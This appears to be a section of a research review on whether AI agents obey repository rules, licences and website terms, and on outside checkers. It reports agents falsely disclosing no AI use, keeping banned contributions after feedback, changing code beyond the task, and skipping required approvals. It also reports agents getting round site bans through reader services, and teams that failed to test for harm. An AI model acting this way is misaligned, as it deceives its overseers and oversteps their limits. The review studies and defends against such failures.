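In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) found that agents also break rules that their software loads for them. The researchers compared instruction files from 268 repositories with the commits that agents made there, and could test 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the commits to which it applied. They always followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 per cent.

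The split is partly an artefact of small samples, because 26.3 per cent of the instructions applied to only one commit and so could score only 0 or 100 per cent. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2 per cent were still at one extreme or the other.

The checking programs were less reliable than SWE-CC's. A reviewer judged that 71.3 per cent of a sample correctly represented the instruction. Some faulty programs understated compliance by requiring the exact file name that an instruction had used as an example, while others overstated it by reporting compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation. The 59.8 per cent is therefore a rough figure, but it suggests that loading the rules automatically is not enough to make agents follow them.

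### Adding a step or stopping

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow rules that extend their work but resist rules that undo it. After feedback, Claude fixed 18 of 19 missing or false disclosures but withdrew only 7 of 30 banned contributions. The 95 per cent intervals for those two rates don't overlap, so small samples can't explain the contrast.

In the quotation condition, the agents saw the ban before they started and still refused in only 3 of 116 runs, so a reluctance to undo finished work can't be the whole explanation either.

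Another explanation is that an agent puts the user's request above text in a repository. An agent asked to fix a bug can also add a disclosure, but it can't fix the bug if it refuses to contribute. This priority makes sense because otherwise anyone who can edit a file in the repository could redirect the agent. Testing a rule that requires an addition but conflicts with the request would help separate the two explanations. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) accidentally created such a conflict with a rule to add safeguards against repeated requests, and three of four agents followed the task instead. That fits the priority explanation, but it was a small study by one person.

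The feedback results count somewhat against that explanation. The agents received a message during the session explicitly asking them to withdraw, yet most kept their contributions. They may still have given more weight to the original request than to an automated check. A better test would put the same ban in the user's request in some runs and in a repository file in others. *Harness-IF* (2026) puts coding rules in different places, such as a project file or the system prompt, but none of its seven families of rules is about declining a task.

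Training may also matter. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers reward coding agents for finishing work and never for stopping, which would also explain why agents do more than users ask. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed code they should have left alone in up to 59.33 per cent of coding tasks. But the most common fault in that benchmark was failing to read required material properly before acting, so agents often skip steps too. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yang and colleagues draw, namely that agents usually add a missing step when someone points it out but usually carry on when a rule requires them to stop.

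The benchmark's definition of refusal is also stricter than many users would want. The GPL allows the consultant to fix the charting program for their own use, even if the project bans AI contributions. The agent should therefore explain the ban and offer to fix the consultant's own copy, but not work on the pull request. RepoComplianceBench treats prepared commits and a pull request description as a submission, so an agent that prepared both would fail even if it added a warning. The agents that falsely ticked "no AI was used" would still be at fault under a looser definition.

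### The licence of reproduced code

Contribution rules govern what a project receives, but an agent can also bring in code that has its own licence. A model may reproduce such code from memory. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 14 models could name the licence of code they reproduced.

Researchers took 4,187 widely copied Python functions with known licences and asked each model to complete them from the opening lines and a description. If the result was too similar to the original to have plausibly been written independently, they counted it as a match and asked the model for the licence. A match required a function of more than ten lines with some complexity, a text similarity above 0.6 and at least one identical comment. When eight developers and lawyers tested this standard on 33 matches, they ruled out independent writing for an average of 32.

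| Model | Close matches | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |

Across all 14 models, only 25 matches involved copyleft code, and the only two correct answers came from Claude. That is too few matches to rank the models, but the overall result is poor. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent on permissive code, but it may not have known where the code came from. Apache 2.0 covers 84 per cent of the permissive functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" could score about the same.

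These models are old, and current agents can search for a source instead of relying on what they learned in training. *CodeGenLink* (2025) is an extension for GitHub Copilot that searches the web for code matching the model's output and reports the licence. It can find several similar copies without establishing which is the original.

No benchmark yet seems to test whether agents meet licence obligations when they add a dependency to a project. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that most tests of coding agents treat the choice of packages as incidental, as long as the code works. *Launder-Bench* (2026) studies whether a program can detect that an agent has rewritten an existing project, but does not determine whether the rewrite complies with the licence.

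SWE-CC comes closest to testing whether agents follow licence terms, with a single rule from the plotting library Matplotlib that requires imported code to have a compatible licence. The checker for this rule treats only new files in one folder as imported code, so it would miss code that an agent pasted anywhere else.

A proper test of licence compliance could give an agent a task that either of two packages would solve, only one of which has a compatible licence. It would also have to include indirect dependencies, where most licence conflicts in Python packages arise, and check that the agent kept the required notices. Until someone runs such a test, the scores for contribution rules are only indirect evidence, because an agent can format every commit correctly and still add a package that the project may not distribute.

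## Checking rules outside the model

Agents often break rules they have read, and even rules their software loads for them. A program outside the model can enforce some of those rules. When the agent proposes an action, the program compares it with the rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

### What an outside program can decide

A language model can't open a page or send an email by itself. It produces a structured request, such as one to fetch a certain address, and ordinary software carries the request out. The checking program sits between the model and that software. Surapani and colleagues argue that it should examine every request at the moment of use, because a broad permission granted at the start of a task gives little guidance on any single action. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation, and it long predates AI agents.

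For the slide deck, the program could intervene whenever the agent fetches a page, adds a file to the deck, runs a program or sends the deck to somebody.

| Proposed action | Rule | What the program can compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the chart's page | No automated access | The site's address with a list of sites that ban agents | Stop |
| Add the photograph to the sales deck | Noncommercial use only | The licence's name with the purpose the consultant stated | Stop |
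| Add it to the deck for a free talk with business cards | Noncommercial use only | Nothing that settles the main purpose | Wait |
| Send the deck for an ordinary free talk | Credit the photographer | The text on the slide with the photographer's name and link | Go ahead if they match |
| Run the charting program | GPL | Nothing, since running it has no conditions | Go ahead |
| Send a slide that contains the program | Include the licence text and source code | The files in the package with a list of required files | Stop if any are missing |
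| Send a slide that merges the program with other code | Copyleft for works based on the program | Nothing that settles what counts as one work | Wait |

The program can decide the first two rows only because people have already done the difficult part. Someone read the website's terms and put the site on the list, and the consultant stated what the deck was for.

The check also has to cover every way to get the same result. In ScrapeBench, GPT-5.2 fetched some websites through third-party reader services. A program that only compared the address of each request with its list would have checked the reader service's address instead of the website's, and allowed the visit.

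### Rules for the browser and guidelines for the model

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a check of this kind for websites. The site's owner publishes a file called agent-permissions.json at a fixed address, and can override it for a single page with a link in that page's code. The file can hold two kinds of rule. The website with the chart might publish one of each:

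```
"resource_rules": [{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": ".download-chart",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}],
"action_guidelines": [{
  "directive": "MUST NOT",
  "description": "Open a trial account under an invented name."
}]
```

The first is a resource rule. It specifies an action and the parts of the page it applies to, which are identified by a label in the page's code, here the download button's label. Before the agent clicks the button, the software that controls its browser looks up the rule and asks the consultant to confirm. If the rule had "allowed" set to false, the software would block the click before it reached the page. Other settings limit how often or at what time of day an agent may do something.

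The second is an action guideline. The browser can't enforce it, because no part of the page corresponds to an invented name. Marro and colleagues' software puts the guideline in the model's prompt, where the model has to weigh it against everything else. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee compliance, and they advise developers to treat the file as untrusted because a malicious site could use the guidelines to plant instructions.

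Marro and colleagues built a library that applies such files and a tool that writes them. A site owner gives the tool an instruction in plain English, such as not letting agents register an account, and the tool crawls the site to find the matching buttons and forms. This shows that the design can be built, but they didn't measure whether agents comply with it. There is reason to expect that agents will often break the guidelines, because coding agents often broke instructions that their software had loaded in the same way.

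Resource rules are firmer but narrow. If a redesign gives the download button a new label, the rule no longer matches it. The rule also doesn't apply if an agent requests the chart's image file directly instead of clicking the button. The file covers only what an agent does on the page, and Marro and colleagues leave later use of the content to signals such as AIPREF and TDMRep. A consultant who had confirmed the download would still have to find out whether the chart may go into a sales deck.

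### How research systems and products ask for permission

Many other systems check an agent against its user's wishes rather than rights holders' terms, but they require the same mechanisms. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research systems and five commercial agents by how each handles three steps.

| Step | Approaches they found |
|---|---|
| Specify the rules | Plain language, security labels, a menu such as "always", "once" or "never", structured rules, or program code |
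| Derive the internal version | A model predicts the rules from the task, a model translates what the user wrote, or a fixed program translates it; some systems use the user's rules unchanged |
| Enforce it | A second model judges each action, a model writes the checking code, a fixed program does the checking, or the user approves each action |

Twelve of the research systems keep the user's effort low. Eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce them predictably, through either a fixed program or the user's own decision. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims, but they list one system, FORGE, in all three groups, so their conclusion may be too strong. None of the systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

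Michael and Roesner tried the five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings for its remote browser and could open Gmail there without asking. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the prompt. OpenAI's Codex let users switch on a model that reviews actions for them, but only for all tools at once. These products change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect how they work.

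A licence check that waits for a person is worth little if the agent can skip the question. Asking too often is also a problem, because people who face many prompts tend to grant more than they should. A consultant who had to approve thirty web pages for a slide deck would probably stop reading long before the last one. The agent should instead ask once what the deck is for, and ask again only when the answer doesn't settle a case.

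### Turning a privacy policy into a monitor

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, built a checker that starts from prose. It compares what an agent does with personal data against the privacy policy of the agent's provider, in four steps:

1. Four language models read the policy separately. Each lists the types of data it covers and, for each type, how the company collects it, why, whom it shares it with and how long it keeps it. AudAgent retains the data types that at least three models found.
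2. A program on the user's computer searches the agent's messages for personal data.
3. A hierarchy of terms links specific items to general ones, so that an email address counts as "contact information".
4. A small state machine follows each type of data from collection to use and disclosure. If a step doesn't fit the policy, AudAgent reports it and can block it.

Users can add their own rules. In one test, a rule barred the agent from sharing personal email addresses with outside tools. When the user asked the agent to complete a friend's contact details, it put the friend's email address into a web search, and AudAgent flagged it.

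The vote in the first step is meant to catch misreadings. Suppose each model judges an entry correctly with probability α, and m of the M models include it. The probability that the entry belongs in the policy is then:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)^(2m − M))

If α is 0.8 and three of the four models agree, the formula gives 0.94. It assumes that the models' errors are independent and that, before the vote, the entry was as likely to belong as not. If all four models always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 0.8. Zheng and colleagues also estimated each model's accuracy by comparing it with the majority, which can't reveal a mistake that most of the models share.

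The accuracy scores are for the second step. On 100 test prompts, AudAgent recognised types of personal data with an F1 score of 0.80. On 100 samples from a harder dataset, the score was 0.57, and AudAgent missed 48 per cent of the personal data. The state machine can't check data that the search has missed. Neither score measures the share of violations that AudAgent catches.

A test with US Social Security numbers is better evidence for outside checks. All four agents refused to enter a user's number into a web search tool. When the researchers described the same tool as one for saving files, the agents running on Claude and Gemini entered the number, the one on DeepSeek asked for confirmation, and only the one on GPT-4o refused. A rule in AudAgent can block the number however the tool is described. In a separate timing test, AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to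 four seconds.

A licence checker built this way would have trouble enforcing limits on purpose. AudAgent reduces every purpose in a policy to "relevant" or "irrelevant", and counts data as relevant if it appears again later in the task. By that test, the photograph would pass once the agent put it on a slide, whether in the sales deck or the free talk.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent that gives part of its task to another agent usually passes on some of its access too, in the form of a credential. The second agent should never receive more access than the first one had. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions open to three agents in a chain, then:

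A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

Without this limit, someone could get around a restriction by having an agent with broader permissions do the work. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

Licence duties don't shrink in this way. They attach to the content, and they add up as agents combine material. If D(x) stands for the duties that come with an item x, then anyone who shares a deck containing the items x₁ to xₙ has at least these duties:

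D(x₁) ∪ D(x₂) ∪ … ∪ D(xₙ)

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it may go. Their main concern is planted instructions, but licences need the same separation.

Suppose three agents make the deck for the free neighbourhood talk. A coordinator gives the work to a picture agent, which finds the photograph and hands the layout to a third agent.

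| Agent | What its credential allows | Is the credential valid? | Information it has about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Search the web, edit the project folder, send email | Yes | None |
| Picture agent | Search the web, edit the project folder | Yes, and narrower | Photographer, source and licence |
| Layout agent | Edit the project folder | Yes, and narrower | A file called photo-17.jpg |

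The layout agent crops the picture and puts it on a slide without a credit. The coordinator emails the deck to the audience. A program that checks only credentials finds nothing wrong, because no agent went beyond its access. But the duty to credit the photographer was not passed on at the second handover, and sending the deck breaches the licence.

Passing on the photographer's name would only partly fix this. The licence also requires users to mention changes, and the picture agent has no information about the crop. Both agents therefore need to write to a record that stays with the picture and lists its creator, source, licence and changes. Before the deck goes out, a program can look up each picture's record and search the slide for the matching credit. The deck should not go out until every picture has a record.

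*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests agency law, which governs people who act for others, as a model for AI agents. Agency law sets out when an agent may delegate to a sub-agent and how much discretion the sub-agent has, and it sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification. By that standard, a layout agent that received an unexplained picture should have asked where it came from.

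Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data between organisations, has a formal way to pass duties on. Its *Policies* document separates the agreement from its enforcement. A contract policy, written in ODRL, records what the provider and the recipient have agreed in a form that people and programs can read. The participants then derive runtime policies from it, written in Rego or a similar language, which their own systems execute.

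In one example, a company pays 500 euros for a dataset that it may use in France and Spain. It may grant use of the data only to its subsidiaries, and a duty called "nextPolicy" requires it to give them a policy that forbids them to grant use to anyone else. A runtime program can check the country before it releases the data, but it can't control what a subsidiary does on its own computers unless the subsidiary runs such a program too. The provider at least has a signed contract with a known company, while a photographer whose picture is on the open web usually has no contract and doesn't know who is using it.

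### Agents in teams check less

The record for the photograph helps only if something checks it, and agents seem to check less when they work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, with one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.

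With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two Opus models and five or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

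The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice harm or fix it. Once the researchers took these three differences into account, 84 per cent of the gap in that task disappeared. They call this diffusion of responsibility. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap less well.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. For the slide deck, one agent would be responsible for the credits on every slide and able to edit them all. The evidence for this is indirect. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved licences. They also studied conflicts between two goals, while the consultant can usually pick another picture. Still, the lost credit is a similar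 failure, since each of the three agents stayed within its own part of the job. A program that checks the finished deck avoids the problem because it runs whether or not any agent takes responsibility.

### Formal rules, trained judgement or both

In experiments, agents often skipped the terms or broke rules they had read, which has strengthened the case for formal rules. A program outside the model makes the same check before every action. Once somebody has approved its rules, it applies them even when an impatient user asks for an exception.

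*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) rejects hard-coding as the main way to make agents obey the law, because it covers only a small, fixed set of rules for problems that somebody foresaw. Legal scholars proposed hard-coding when computers could not interpret ordinary legal language, which current models can do with some reliability. This is a good objection to formal rules for whole legal systems, but a weaker one to formal rules for a standard licence that millions of pictures share. Formal rules also reproduce any mistakes made in encoding them, including those a model makes when it translates its own constraints.

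Strict enforcement has drawbacks even when the rules are encoded correctly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automation could also give rarely enforced rules an effect that their drafters never intended. Website terms are a likely example. Most of the sites in ScrapeBench counted as prohibiting scraping, some because of a general ban on copying. A program that enforced all these clauses literally would keep the consultant's agent off most of the web, including sites whose owners would welcome it.

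The alternative is to leave the terms in prose and train agents to interpret and obey them. Kolt and colleagues want an agent to respect copyright law when it builds a website, whether or not that law applies to the agent itself. Where the rules don't settle a case, the agent could use lawyers' methods, such as comparing it with earlier cases or considering the rule's purpose. This approach suits the free talk with business cards because nobody has to foresee the case, and the agent can compare it with Creative Commons' explanations and give the consultant its reasons.

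Lawyers' methods of interpreting terms can lead to different answers. Suppose a website's terms forbid visitors to "copy any part of this site". An agent that follows the literal wording might refuse to open a page, because a browser copies every page it displays. An agent that considers the rule's purpose would open the page but not republish it. Developers have to choose between such methods, and the site's owner may not learn which one they chose.

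The argument for training agents to follow the law also applies less well to private terms. Kolt and colleagues base much of it on the legitimacy of laws made by public, accountable institutions, whereas a company writes its website's terms in its own interest. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues focus on high-stakes settings such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent could meet their standard and still break a promise in a website's terms. Current agents also often read a rule and then fail to obey it, which training would have to fix. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, not a complete solution. They list formal guarantees as one option for the level of assurance, so their approach leaves room for outside checks.

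A mixed system can assign each part of the photograph's licence to whatever handles it best. A program stores the licence's name, holds the deck until the consultant has stated its purpose, and checks the credit line. If the purpose is unclear, the model finds the relevant clause and shows it to the consultant, who decides or asks the photographer. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that creators have agents too, which would negotiate access, credit and payment with the users' agents. They also propose legal, technical and institutional supervision, because such agents could collude or fail to coordinate.

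When rules are split between a formal file and prose, the two can conflict, or an agent may follow only the file. Under P3P, many websites published codes that contradicted their own prose. In ScrapeBench, agents often treated robots.txt as complete and disregarded the terms. A formal file should therefore contain a marker if the prose adds conditions, and a checker that finds the marker should wait for someone to read them. The checker can block an action because of a formal ban alone, but it should rely on a formal permission alone only if that permission covers every condition.

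ScrapeBench can't show how much the form of a rule matters, because the sites with a ban in robots.txt are different from those with a ban only in their terms. A direct test would give the same agents the same terms in different forms. One group of runs could use a prose licence, and another could use an ODRL version in the prompt. In a third group, a program would enforce the ODRL version, and a fourth would combine the program with the prose licence. Researchers would need to report compliance and over-refusal rates for each group. They should also include doubtful cases, such as the business cards, because a test with only clear cases would favour the formal version.
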